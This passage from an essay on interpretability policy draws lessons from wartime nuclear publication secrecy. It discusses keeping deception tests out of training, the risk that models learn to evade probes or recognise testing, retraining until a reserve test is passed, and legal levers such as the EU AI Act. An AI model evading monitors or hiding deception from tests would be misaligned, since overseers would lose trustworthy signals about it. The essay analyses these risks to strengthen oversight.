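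The second attempt went better. In 1940 researchers at Columbia University found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded them not to publish. That June, however, two Californian physicists published their discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee to which American journals sent sensitive papers. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors whose papers were held back could still receive credit later.

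In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. The unpublished American result may have contributed to this, but historians disagree about how much, since some German scientists suspected that the graphite was impure, and purer graphite would have been expensive. Secrecy also alerted the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

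Breit's arrangement for credit is probably the most useful part of the precedent for AI, because researchers need publications for their careers. The rest is harder to copy. Voluntary restraint failed in 1939 because one capable group refused, even though only a few laboratories were involved. It worked in 1940 because a handful of journals controlled publication and the war gave their editors a reason to cooperate. Today anyone can post a paper online. The physicists also knew in advance which results mattered, such as the number of neutrons released by fission, while interpretability researchers usually learn which findings matter only after somebody has used them.

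### Keeping some tools out of training

A finding can be public and still be worth keeping out of training. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that if researchers release good tests for deception, companies may train their models to pass them, so the tests would no longer show how a model behaves in other situations. They recommend holding some tests back. The dispute over training on internal signals has made this advice more important.

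A tool that developers keep out of training can also show whether training has made another tool unreliable. If a probe used in training raises far fewer alarms than before, but the tool kept out of training raises almost as many as before, the model has probably learned to evade the probe.

Keeping a tool out of the training program is not enough, though, if the developer may try again as often as it likes. Suppose a reserve test catches 90% of deceptive models. A company trains a deceptive model, fails the test, adjusts the training and repeats this up to 20 times. If every version is still deceptive and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

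1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

With three attempts it is 27%. So someone has to count the attempts as well as read the result, and that person should not be under pressure to release the model.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to admit independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how well people oversee the company's AI agents. If the evaluators also brought their own tests that the company had never seen, it could not train on those tests, even by accident.

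### Whether the law gives developers a reason

Existing law gives AI developers only weak reasons to use interpretability. Lenders, for instance, must explain their decisions, but they can do this by using a simpler model, so the rule discourages opaque models more than it encourages explaining them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can currently meet these duties with black-box tests and written reasoning, without examining a model's activations. However, the Act requires evaluations to use tools "reflecting the state of the art". If examining activations became a standard part of evaluation, regulators could start to expect it without a new law.

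By the time civil aviation regulators required crack-growth calculations, engineers could say how large a crack an inspector might miss. Interpretability has few comparable figures. A regulator that wanted to require a probe for detecting deception in 2026 could not set a required accuracy for models that can tell when they are being tested, because nobody knows how to measure that accuracy reliably.

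Some useful rules could be introduced before the science improves. A law could require developers to preserve the weights of any model involved in a serious incident, record how many times they tested a model before release, and let independent investigators examine its activations. Companies would then have a reason to develop better tools themselves, so they could anticipate what investigators would find.
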